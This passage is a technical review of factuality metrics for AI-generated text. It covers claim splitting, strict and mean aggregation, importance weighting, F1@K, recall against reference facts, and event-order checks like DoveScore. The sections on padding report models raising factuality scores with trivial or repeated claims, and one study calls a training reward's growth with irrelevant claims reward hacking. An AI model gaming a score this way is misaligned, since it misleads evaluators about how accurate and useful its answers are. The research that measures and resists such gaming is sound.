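The main argument for splitting is that strong evidence for most of a claim can hide an error in the rest. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives an example from SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Two of the claims attribute the same two effects on nerve cells to a gene variant, APOE4, but one adds that the variant delays the degeneration of certain neurons, and the other adds that it causes this degeneration. A verifier accepted both claims when it judged each one whole, but rejected the false ending when it judged the three parts separately. Magomere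 and colleagues found similar errors in their own system. When the splitter left a statement with several parts in one piece, the verifier sometimes accepted it on evidence for only some of them.

Splitting may also help with search, because a query about one fact is more specific than a query about three.

The main argument against splitting is that it adds a step that can go wrong. *WiCE* (2023) reports that, in a manual check of 30 examples, its splitter left out a clause in 16.7 percent and split too finely in 13.3 percent. Under the strict rule, which accepts a claim only if every part is supported, each extra part is another chance to reject a true claim. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5 percent of supported parts, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 23 percent of true claims that have five parts. The same rule makes false claims more likely to be rejected, so splitting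 tends to catch more errors but also raises more false alarms.

### When splitting helped and when it hurt

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested splitting with several prompts, verifiers and kinds of text. GPT-4o-mini split each text using the prompt from FActScore, WiCE or VeriScore. The program then searched for evidence on each part, and a verifier scored each one. A text counted as supported if the harmonic mean of the scores was above 0.5. The table compares balanced accuracy with and without splitting.

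| Texts | Verifier | No splitting | VeriScore prompt | WiCE prompt | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, about 34 tokens | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, about 34 tokens | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers, about 67 tokens | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, about 67 tokens | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

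Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting helps weak verifiers and tends to harm strong ones, but the results fit this only loosely. AlignScore, which started barely above guessing, gained at most two points, and GPT-4o-mini, a stronger verifier, also gained two points with the VeriScore prompt. The evidence is clearer that very fine splitting harmed the better verifiers. The FActScore prompt produced the most claims, 8.7 per ChatGPT answer compared with 5.1 for VeriScore, and gave the worst results with both MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini.

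Hu and colleagues then examined cases in which the verdict was right without splitting but wrong with it. They found four types of error: splitting omitted details or logical relations such as cause and contrast, left references ambiguous, divided the claim too finely into repetitive or trivial parts, or changed its meaning.

One answer about the Su-57, a Russian fighter jet, ended by saying that the jet's success would depend on factors such as its performance in combat. The FActScore prompt split this into several claims, including "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which doesn't mention the jet or its success. The VeriScore prompt dropped the sentence. These errors are typical of the two prompts, since FActScore's more often split sentences too finely and VeriScore's more often left content out.

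When GPT-4o-mini judged the ChatGPT answers, having a model diagnose and repair the splits raised balanced accuracy from 57.9 to 67.0 percent for the FActScore prompt and from 67.3 to 68.3 percent for VeriScore's. Both corrected results exceed the 65.3 percent achieved without splitting.

Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula for the change in accuracy:

$$\Delta = A(k_d)(1-E) - A(k_o)(1-e_r)$$

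A(k) is the verifier's accuracy on text of complexity k, where k_o is the complexity of the original text and k_d is that of its parts. The error rate of a single search is e_r, and E combines the errors from splitting and from all the searches. If e_r is 0.05 and E is 0.15, a weak verifier with an accuracy of 0.60 on whole texts and 0.80 on parts gains 0.11 from splitting, while a strong one with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 loses about 0.05. These numbers are illustrative, because Hu and colleagues did not measure the error rates.

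One experiment tested how the best number of parts depends on the length of the text. It joined one to nine single-sentence claims from Microsoft's Copilot answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of parts. For a single sentence, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For five sentences, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four parts, then fell to 0.79 with nine. The best number of parts was never greater than the number of sentences, so splitting below the sentence level did not help.

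Other results also suggest that the benefit of splitting depends on the verifier. *QuanTemp* (2024), which uses real-world claims about numbers, reports that splitting improved macro-F1 by 31.6 percent with entailment models. *MiniCheck* reports that splitting made almost no difference with GPT-4 as the verifier, at two to four times the cost.

Instead of splitting a claim, a system can use the extra computation to reason about the whole claim more than once. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham and colleagues (2025) had a model reason about a claim several times and trained a second model to choose the best attempt. Using this method only on claims that seemed complex improved performance on QuanTemp by 18.8 percent over a single attempt. It corrected one error that splitting the claim would not have fixed, a supposed conflict between equal amounts in Kenyan shillings and US dollars.

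### Matching claim size to the verifier

In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) looked for the claim size that suits each verifier. They define a claim's atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so one fact gives 0, two give 1 and four give 2. They merged atomic facts from the FActScore study into larger claims and measured each verifier's confidence, which is the difference between the probabilities it assigns to "true" and "false".

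With retrieved evidence, confidence was highest for claims containing one fact when the verifier was Llama 3 8B, two when it was Inst-LLaMA and four when it was a small model trained on FActScore data. Confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.88 across verifiers and claim sizes, so Lu and colleagues used it as the reward for training DyDecomp. At each step, DyDecomp either splits a claim in two or leaves it whole, and in Magomere and colleagues' tests it rarely split anything.

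Lu and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 0.12, but only for claims taken from PerplexityAI's biographies. The next table averages their results for claims of two and four facts, with Llama 3 8B as the verifier.

| Source of claims | DyDecomp | Average of four fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| PerplexityAI | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 0.74 |

On the ChatGPT claims, DyDecomp usually made the verifier more confident but less accurate, probably because the verifier accepted more claims after DyDecomp split them. Accepting more claims would raise accuracy on PerplexityAI's claims, which seem to have been mostly true, and lower it on ChatGPT's, where a claim with several facts usually contained an error. The experiment supports the idea that verifiers differ in the claim size they handle best, but a verifier's confidence alone does not reliably indicate that size.

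### TriQua: a core fact with separate qualifiers

Small claims lose context, and a large claim fails completely if one detail is wrong. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to avoid both problems by keeping details attached to a claim but scoring them separately. TriQua represents a simple fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For a complex fact, it adds qualifiers, which are label-value pairs for details such as time, place, cause or conditions.

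Their example is a two-sentence text about France. The first sentence places the country in Europe, and the second gives its population in 2026 as 64.5 million, not counting the overseas departments. TriQua extracts two facts:

- (France, is located in, Europe)
- (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with one qualifier for the year 2026 and another for the exclusion of overseas departments

The verifier judges each triple together with its qualifiers and names any wrong part. A program then matches the wrong words to the triple or qualifier that contains them. Each triple and each qualifier counts as one unit, and the score is

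$$\text{TriQuaScore} = \frac{\text{supported units}}{\text{all units}}$$

The program counts repeated units only once. The France text has four units (two triples and two qualifiers), so if only the year is wrong, the text scores 3/4. VeriScore extracts two whole sentences from the same text, so the wrong year would reduce the text's score to 1/2.

RefChecker, an earlier system that uses only triples, also extracts four units, but three of them contain the population figure. If that figure is wrong, all three should fail, for a score of 0.25. TriQua would give 0.75, because the two qualifiers don't contain the wrong number. TriQua therefore counts the error once instead of three times, but it also gives credit for the date and scope of a false statement.

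Liu and colleagues ran the three methods with five recent open models and compared the results with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study. The ranges in the table cover all five models, and the average error is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Correlation with human scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 0.89–0.91 | 0.079–0.085 |
| RefChecker | 0.86–0.90 | 0.085–0.101 |
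| VeriScore | 0.88–0.89 | 0.087–0.090 |

TriQua had the smallest error with every model, but only by a small margin, and RefChecker ranked the biographies slightly better with three of the five models. The human scores are also shares of atomic facts, which favors a method that counts similar units. When Liu and colleagues scored each TriQua fact as a whole, the correlation fell only to between 0.88 and 0.90, but the average error rose to between 0.092 and 0.101. Scoring the parts of a fact separately therefore seems to help mainly by bringing the unit count closer to the human one.

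They also tested whether splitting improves a supported-or-unsupported verdict, using ClearFacts, a collection of short claims with evidence. The same model split and judged the claims. The table gives overall F1 scores.

| Method | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| TriQua | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| VeriScore | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| RefChecker | 81.1 | 81.5 |

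Judging the whole claim worked best with both models, although TriQua nearly matched it with the larger one. TriQua lost points mainly by rejecting supported claims, because it rejected a whole claim if it rejected any part. In a manual review of 50 errors with the smaller model, most came from this strictness or from wrong or ambiguous human labels.

Liu and colleagues point out that the test favored judging whole claims because the evidence was already supplied, so splitting claims could not improve the search for it.

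### Giving each part its own evidence

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested whether splitting fails because the verifier receives the same large body of evidence for every part. They used 399 complex rumors posted on Twitter during breaking news, split into 1,169 parts. Annotators judged each part and marked the sentences in news articles that justified their verdict.

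A 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each rumor was true. It always received the full claim, but the other information varied.

| Information given with the claim | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, no parts | 0.564 |
| Parts with human verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with human verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
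| Parts without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |
| Parts with the model's own verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.596 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim improves the verdict only when each part has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. The model scored highest when it was given the correct verdict on every part and only had to combine them. Without those verdicts, splitting the claim and matching evidence to each part gave a lower score than not splitting it.

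The last two rows are closer to real use, but they seem to come from a smaller test set. Matched evidence was clearly better than repeated evidence in these rows, but its lead over the unsplit claims was within the variation between runs. People had also selected the matched evidence, which an automatic checker would have to do itself.

On two other datasets, which had no matched evidence, adding the parts did not help. Macro-F1 fell from 0.737 to 0.725 on claims about COVID-19, a drop that may be due to chance, and from 0.755 to 0.688 on a broader set of claims.

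### Judging the parts with the full claim in view

Another remedy is to use the parts to find evidence and then judge the full claim. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) presents a method called SIFT, which splits claims by six fixed questions: who, what, when, where, why and how. For each question that applies, a model copies the relevant words from the evidence, and the program combines the results into a verdict. The model then checks whether the evidence supports the full claim and revises the verdict if necessary.

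The table shows accuracy for two small models on FEVER, which has short claims with one piece of evidence, and 5PILS, which has longer claims and several retrieved documents. In the last row, atomic facts replace the six questions.

| Method | FEVER, Gemma2-9B | FEVER, Qwen3-4B | 5PILS, Gemma2-9B | 5PILS, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 88.7 | 88.2 | 74.8 | 71.8 |
| Six fixed questions | 61.1 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 71.1 |
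| Six questions, then the full claim (SIFT) | 78.7 | 84.5 | 69.9 | 74.3 |
| Atomic facts | 93.3 | 87.2 | 76.5 | 66.5 |

Across three models and four datasets, asking the same six questions about every claim was less accurate than judging the whole claim in 10 of 12 combinations, by up to 27.6 points. SIFT recovered 53.2 percent of the lost accuracy in those 10 cases. Splitting claims into atomic facts gave accuracy much closer to that of whole-claim judging, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so much of the loss came from using the same questions for every claim.

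Dey and Collomosse also measured whether the evidence a model cites for a "supported" verdict entails the claim. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whole claims on a fourth dataset, its accuracy was 67.4 percent, but only 29.7 percent of its "supported" verdicts had adequate cited evidence, as measured by an entailment model. With SIFT, accuracy fell to 53.8 percent, while the share with adequate evidence rose to 68.1 percent. Splitting can therefore make a verdict easier to audit even when it makes the label less accurate.

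### The end-to-end gains in CREDENCE

Tran and colleagues report the most consistent gains with CREDENCE, which prompts a model to split a claim while keeping all names, numbers and words such as "said" or "announced". A program checks the resulting claims for compound claims, missing details and repetition, then repairs what it can. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for entailment serves as the verifier. The table shows its accuracy in percent on five fact-checking datasets.

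| Dataset | No splitting | CREDENCE | FActScore prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| PubHealth | 68.8 | 69.9 | 68.6 |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1 | 67.0 | 58.3 |
| SciFact | 54.1 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
| CovidFact | 69.1 | 71.2 | 49.4 |

CREDENCE did better than the FActScore prompt on every dataset, possibly because the FActScore prompt lost details. In one claim, it dropped the number from "1,000 years", and in another it turned what people "said they thought" into a plain statement of their belief.

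The gains over unsplit claims are less convincing. Three are about two points or less, and the two large ones start from very low accuracy. Tran and colleagues count 64 supported and 124 refuted claims in SciFact, so labeling every claim refuted would score 66 percent, above the 54.1 percent accuracy achieved without splitting.

The paper also gives two conflicting rules for combining verdicts, first a majority vote and later a rule that one refuted part refutes the whole claim. The APOE4 example comes out as refuted only under the second rule, because two of its three parts were supported. That rule also favors "refuted", the more common label in SciFact, so part of the gain may come from labeling more claims as refuted. Only 12 percent of the SciFact claims join several statements with a conjunction, so errors hidden in such claims could not account for a 25.8-point gain on their own.

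### Choosing by task

When evidence is supplied, a strong verifier should usually judge a short claim whole, because splitting takes more computation and tends to result in more true claims being rejected. Splitting is worth testing with a weaker verifier, preferably with parts that keep the dates and conditions from the original claim.

A long text is worth splitting, because a single verdict on several paragraphs gives a user little information and verifiers become less accurate as the text grows. Parts about a sentence long are a sensible starting point. Finer splitting is useful mainly for scoring how much of the text is wrong.

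A checker that has to search for evidence could search for each part of the claim separately, then judge the whole claim against everything it finds. This would keep the more specific queries without requiring every part to pass on its own, but none of these studies compared it directly with searching for the whole claim.

Splitting a claim is worthwhile when the user needs to know which words are unsupported, even if it doesn't improve the label. The checker can label the full claim and use the parts to locate the error. If the verdicts on the parts disagree with the label, a person can review the claim.

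## How verdicts are combined, and what the total leaves out

Once the verifier has judged every claim, the checker combines the verdicts into one result. The rule it uses determines how much a single error affects that result.

### The strict rule and the mean rule

Suppose an article reports that the Knicks beat the Rockets, that the fans were excited and that the next game is on Friday. A three-sentence summary gets the last two points right but says that the Knicks beat the Bucks. It scores 0 under the strict rule and 2/3, or 0.67, under the mean rule. If v is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one, the two rules for n claims are

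$$\text{strict} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} v_i \qquad\qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

The strict rule matches the definition of factual consistency, though human annotators may not always apply it. It suits systems that must decide whether to withhold a text. The current benchmark FACTS Grounding also sets a standard for whole responses. According to *Thomson* (2026), it tests whether long answers stay fully grounded in supplied documents of up to 32,000 tokens. The mean rule is more useful for comparing models, because it distinguishes a text with one error from a text with ten.

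Under the mean rule, the same error lowers the score less in a longer text. A twelve-sentence summary whose only error is naming the wrong opponent would score 0.92. A developer who accepts everything above 0.9 would reject the short summary and accept the long one, although both misreport who lost.

Under the strict rule, longer texts cause more false alarms, just as splitting a claim into more parts does. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5 percent of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, a text with ten claims, all supported, has a 0.95¹⁰ (about 0.60) chance of passing, so about 40 percent of such texts fail. With 35 supported claims, about the average number of claims in ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study, 83 percent fail. To keep false alarms at 5 percent for ten-claim texts, the verifier could wrongly reject only about one supported claim in 200.

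False alarms can also make a checker seem better at finding errors than it is. Suppose one of ten claims is unsupported and the verifier recognizes such claims 80 percent of the time. The strict rule flags the text 87 percent of the time rather than 80, because the verifier sometimes misses the real error but wrongly rejects at least one of the other nine claims. A test that counts only flagged texts would credit the checker for those cases.

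### Weighting claims by importance

An average with equal weights penalizes a wrong dosage in a medical answer as much as a wrong middle name. If an answer has ten claims, either error alone reduces the score to 0.9. A weighted average can penalize the dosage error more. If the dosage has a weight of 6 and the other nine claims each have a weight of 1, a wrong dosage gives 9/15, or 0.60, and a wrong middle name gives 14/15, or 0.93. These weights are illustrative, and there is no agreed way to set them.

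*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids numerical weights. In its VITAL metrics, GPT-4o ranks the claims in an answer by how directly they address the question, whether or not they are correct, and labels each one vital, okay or less important. One metric is the share of vital claims that the source supports. Another applies the strict rule to the vital claims alone and flags the answer if any of them is unsupported.

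Two further metrics measure what an answer leaves out. GPT-4o uses documents supplied with the question to list the facts, called nuggets, that a good answer should contain, and labels each one vital or okay. The metrics report the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains and whether any are missing.

To test these metrics, the researchers collected 6,733 questions from six datasets and had GPT-4o answer each in a paragraph. They then had it make two altered versions of each answer, one omitting the most important piece of information and one falsifying it. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the false version changes "Apache" to "Sioux" but leaves the rest unchanged, including a later mention of the Chiricahua Apache. The table gives percentages for questions with a single correct answer.

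| Measure | Unaltered | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims that are supported (FActScore) | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Vital claims that are supported | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Vital nuggets included | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers missing a vital nugget | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

Falsifying the answer to the question lowered FActScore by only 6 points, but it lowered the share of supported vital claims by 24 points. Only the nugget measures reflected the removal of the answer. FActScore and the share of supported vital claims barely changed, because they measure precision and the remaining claims were still supported.

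The strict version responds most strongly to a false answer, but it also flags 45 percent of the unaltered answers. Some of those probably contain real errors and others may be false alarms, but Wanner and colleagues have no human labels to tell them apart.

For open-ended requests, such as a biography, it is less clear which facts matter most. GPT-4o labeled an average of 11.3 claims per unaltered answer as vital, compared with 4.3 for the single-answer questions. Falsifying a key fact reduced FActScore by 5 points and the share of supported vital claims by 7, so VITAL's advantage nearly disappeared.

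The open-ended results also show roughly how much unsupported verdicts cluster in the same answers. The source supported 83 percent of the vital claims in the unaltered answers. If the unsupported claims were spread independently, about 88 percent of answers would contain at least one, but only 53 percent did. Variation in the number of vital claims per answer may explain part of this gap. Clustering would reduce the false alarms from the strict rule, so the 40 percent figure for ten claims is probably too high for a real verifier with the same error rate.

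The test favors VITAL because the same model chose which fact to falsify and which claims to call vital, using nearly the same criterion. People might choose differently, and their choice would depend on why they asked. The researchers also tried weights that decline steadily down the ranking, but note that this assumes every claim is strictly more important than the next, which is seldom true.

### Padding with trivial or repeated facts

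Adding a supported sentence raises the average verdict without removing any errors. A model can therefore raise its score by adding claims that are almost certain to pass. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Core* that a biography of Joe Biden that states ten times that he is a human would get a perfect score.

Their method, also called Core, runs between splitting and verification and selects which claims to count. It keeps the set with the greatest total weight:

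$$\text{maximize } \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to } x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if claim } i \text{ or } j \text{ entails the other}$$

Here x is 1 if Core keeps the claim and 0 if it drops it. The condition prevents two claims from both counting if one follows from the other. For example, a text about the astronaut Michael Collins might yield the claims that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11. Core keeps only one of these. Because splitters sometimes produce claims that the original text does not entail, a further condition limits how many such claims Core can select.

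The weight w measures how informative a claim is. Core starts with a list of statements that are true of almost any subject in the domain, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A trained model estimates the probability p of the claim given each of these statements, and the weight is the lowest value of −log p. If a famous person has a 0.1 probability of being a footballer and a 0.001 probability of playing for AC Milan, those claims have weights of 2.3 and 6.9. Core drops any claim that follows directly from the list, and usually selects a specific claim over a vague one that follows from it.

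This also stops a model from getting partial credit by listing alternatives. If a text says that a coin landed both heads and tails, an ordinary splitter may turn this into two claims, one of which is true. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false.

To test Core, Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to write biographies that were either uninformative or repetitive. The table shows their FActScores in percent.

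| Biographies | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Without Core, GPT-2 could score 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies with text that contained almost no information. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact before it can repeat it.

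In another experiment, the researchers falsified about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

These tests show that Core resists two specific tricks, but the researchers did not compare its scores for ordinary text with human judgments, so we don't know whether those scores are more accurate. On ordinary answers to medical questions, Core lowered the score given by SAFE, the search-based method, from 83.4 to 71.3 percent, and it is unclear how much of that drop was justified.

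Padding also occurs in models that were not trained to exploit the score. Amatya and colleagues looked for claims that were supported but did not address the prompt. Excluding one training method that produced extremely short answers, they found such claims in 36 to 46 percent of biographies, depending on the method. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general fact-seeking questions. The true effect is probably smaller, because the model that judged relevance often removed relevant claims. In a human check, it was correct on 99 percent of the claims it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed.

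Irrelevant claims matter more when developers use a score to train a model. One of the training methods, FactGRPO, rewards supported claims, and its reward rose with the number of irrelevant ones in a biography. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model exploits a flaw in its reward. The reward does give a model an incentive to add irrelevant claims, but 36 percent of FactGRPO's biographies contained them, at the low end of the range, so this comparison does not show that training increased the padding.

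### Short answers and F1@K

A model can also raise its average by writing less. Zhao and colleagues asked a model for biographies of different lengths and found that 94.5 percent of claims were supported at 100 words, 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at about 500. The longest biographies probably contain almost five times as many supported facts as the shortest, despite their lower score.

F1@K, which SAFE introduced and VeriScore adopted, addresses this by requiring a minimum number of supported claims for full marks. Let S be the number of supported claims in an answer and T the total number. In the form given by *FactCorrector* (2026), the measure is

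$$P = \frac{S}{T} \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

The score is 0 if no claim is supported. The next table gives three examples with K set to 20.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and fully accurate | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Long and mostly accurate | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
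| Long and half wrong | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

An answer with twenty errors scores twice as high as an answer with none. This scoring may be reasonable for a biography, but not for a question that needs only four facts.

F1@K does give evasive answers low scores. Amatya and colleagues tested a model trained mainly on very short answers to quiz questions. Its biographies averaged 0.6 claims each, but it had the highest precision in the comparison, at 0.374, compared with 0.351 for the untrained model. With irrelevant claims removed, its F1@20 was 0.036, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model.

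Precision also depends on how answers with no claims are handled. On the general questions, the same model's precision was 0.101 when these answers counted as 0 and 0.781 when they were left out.

The choice of K has a large effect on the score. Song and colleagues used medians ranging from 11 for user conversations with ChatGPT to 32 for a set of detailed factual questions. An answer with 11 claims, all supported, would score 1.00 in the first domain and 0.51 in the second. The median also depends on which models are compared. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

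Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favors long answers. In their tests, a newer version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 out of 100, while the previous version averaged 56.0. They attribute the drop to the newer version's shorter answers, which averaged about 9 sentences, compared with about 16 for the older one.

### Measuring recall against a list of facts

F1@K counts supported claims regardless of whether they are the ones the question calls for. An answer can reach K supported claims with background details and still omit the main point. Measuring recall properly requires a list of what the answer should contain, which is a form of gold reference.

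In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built lists of reference facts for 1,096 real questions. For 649 questions that people had asked chatbots, they collected answers from four large models, split them into facts and kept the facts that a web search supported. For the other 447, which came from Reddit, they took the facts from popular human answers. They excluded questions with no definite answer, such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo. Recall is the share of the listed facts that a new answer contains, so unlike ROUGE, it doesn't depend on matching wording.

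In one example, a user asked why English is not the official language of the United States. The answer from Llama 3.1 70B was that English is the most widely spoken language and that the country has no official language at the federal level. Every claim in the answer was supported, so its precision was 100 percent, but it left out the reason, and its recall was 33.7 percent.

Recall depends heavily on who wrote the reference answers. GPT-4o's recall was 77.1 percent on the chatbot questions and 16.5 percent on the Reddit questions, while its precision was 85.1 and 80.7 percent. Its recall on the chatbot questions is probably inflated, because GPT-4o was one of the four models whose answers supplied the facts. Its recall on the Reddit questions may understate the quality of its answers, since several people answering a question mention many things that a good answer could leave out. The measure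 also gives every listed fact the same weight. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead takes its reference facts from retrieved documents and weights recall by importance.

Other researchers measure recall without preparing lists in advance. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compare an answer with a set of documents and report the share of relevant facts that it covers. They tested three ways to do this:

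- The entailment method splits the answer and the documents into facts, drops irrelevant ones and tests which facts entail which. It needs many comparisons. With 20 facts in the answer and 60 in the documents, there are 5,940.
- The question method generates questions from all the texts, answers them from each text and compares the answers.
- The direct method gives a language model the question, documents and answer, and has it list the covered and missing facts.

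The researchers used two datasets in which the documents contradict each other and they knew which documents each answer reflected. On average across the two datasets, the best version of the direct method gave scores consistent with this information 85 percent of the time, and the best version of the question method did so 81 percent of the time. The entailment method was worse with every model they tried, probably because it compares isolated facts without context. In a manual check of 50 answers, the direct method's output was fully correct for 88 percent, the question method's for 66 percent and the entailment method's for 48 percent.

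The direct method was more sensitive to the choice of model and sometimes failed to match facts that were worded differently in long documents. All three methods also assume that the documents are reliable. If a document contains a false statement, an answer that rightly omits it loses points.

### True statements in a false order

Metrics with better weights and recall measures still treat a text as a list of separate facts. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that such a list cannot express how facts are ordered or grouped, and that most of the improved metrics add only one feature to it.

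Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested the effect of reordering true statements. In their example, Mike hit Amy, the couple broke up, and Amy later went to the movies with John. A false version says that Amy went to the movies with John, Mike hit her, and they broke up. Each of the three statements is true, but the new order suggests that Mike hit Amy because she went out with John. A checker that judges each statement separately will give this version a perfect score.

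MontageLie is a benchmark built from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary in chronological order, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new text one event at a time, presenting each event as happening after the previous one. Two people checked a sample of 200 texts and judged that, at each difficulty level, at least 98 percent kept the original events and at least 96 percent had a different meaning.

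The benchmark has four levels of manipulation, based on the share of event pairs in the wrong order:

$$\text{shuffle degree} = \frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

In the story about Amy, two of the three pairs are reversed, so the degree is 0.67. The ranges are 0.80 to 0.90 for easy texts, 0.55 to 0.65 for medium, 0.30 to 0.40 for hard, and 0.05 to 0.15 for extreme. The benchmark also includes paraphrases that keep the original meaning, some of which use devices such as flashbacks.

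The table gives AUC-ROC, which is the AUC used for other checkers, so a score of 50 is no better than guessing. The last row is the researchers' own method.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| AlignScore | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
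| SummaC, learned weights | 56.54 | 56.02 | 55.17 | 55.68 | 55.85 |
| ROUGE-2 | 54.57 | 54.93 | 54.71 | 54.63 | 54.71 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

None of the existing methods averaged above 65, and FActScore did no better than guessing. The same model scored almost 14 points higher when it judged the whole text than when it judged atomic facts for FActScore, so splitting the text into facts lost much of the useful information.

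Judging the whole text was still not reliable, but the strongest commercial model tested was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and the largest open model had 70 billion parameters. Current models may do much better.

### How DoveScore checks the order

DoveScore, which Zheng and colleagues propose as a remedy, adds a check of event order to the usual steps:

1. A language model splits the text into event facts, which happen at some point in time, and descriptive facts, which don't depend on order.
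2. The model checks each fact against the source. This gives the share of supported event facts, S_E, and the share of supported descriptive facts, S_D.
3. The model sorts the supported events twice, once according to the source and once according to the text. The order score, S_O, is 1 minus the shuffle degree between the two lists.
4. The program combines the three numbers, where α is the share of all facts that are events:

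$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \, S_E \, S_O + (1-\alpha)\, S_D$$

Suppose the false version of the story also says, correctly, that Amy is beautiful. It then has three event facts and one descriptive fact, so α is 3/4. The source supports all four, so S_E and S_D are both 1. Two of the three event pairs are reversed, so S_O is 1/3. The total is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4, or 0.50, while an ordinary average of the four verdicts would be 1.

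Zheng and colleagues report a gain of over 8 percent, which is DoveScore's 8.6-point lead over AlignScore, the best existing method that splits the text. DoveScore leads FActScore by 14.8 points when both use the same model. But it is only one point ahead of GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text, and slightly behind it on the extreme texts. Its main advantage is that it shows which events are out of order.

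The order score is also an average, with every pair of events weighted equally. Ten events form 45 pairs, so reversing two neighboring events lowers S_O only to 0.98, even if those two are the blow and the outing. This may partly explain the weak result on the extreme texts, where few pairs are reversed. The method also relies on a model to work out the order of events in a long source, a step the researchers say needs more work.

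### False cause, misleading omission and misattribution

A text can also present events in the right order but with an invented causal connection. Song and colleagues discuss a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A source may support both the victory and the reputation, but not the claim that one strengthened the other. If the splitter produces only the first two claims, the method never checks the connection.

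To measure how often splitters lose such connections, four annotators in the VeriFact study examined 451 facts that SAFE's splitter had extracted from chatbot answers to 14 prompts. On average, the splitter extracted 24.5 facts per answer and missed 1.24 facts about time or cause. In an answer about the price of gold, for example, it dropped a causal link expressed by the word "making".

VeriFact tries to restore these connections. Three language models look for lost links and incomplete facts, and a model then writes the missing claims so that the verifier can judge them. In a later test, this reduced missing facts from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer. Liu and colleagues did not report how many of the lost connections were false, so the study measures only how often a false causal claim could go unchecked.

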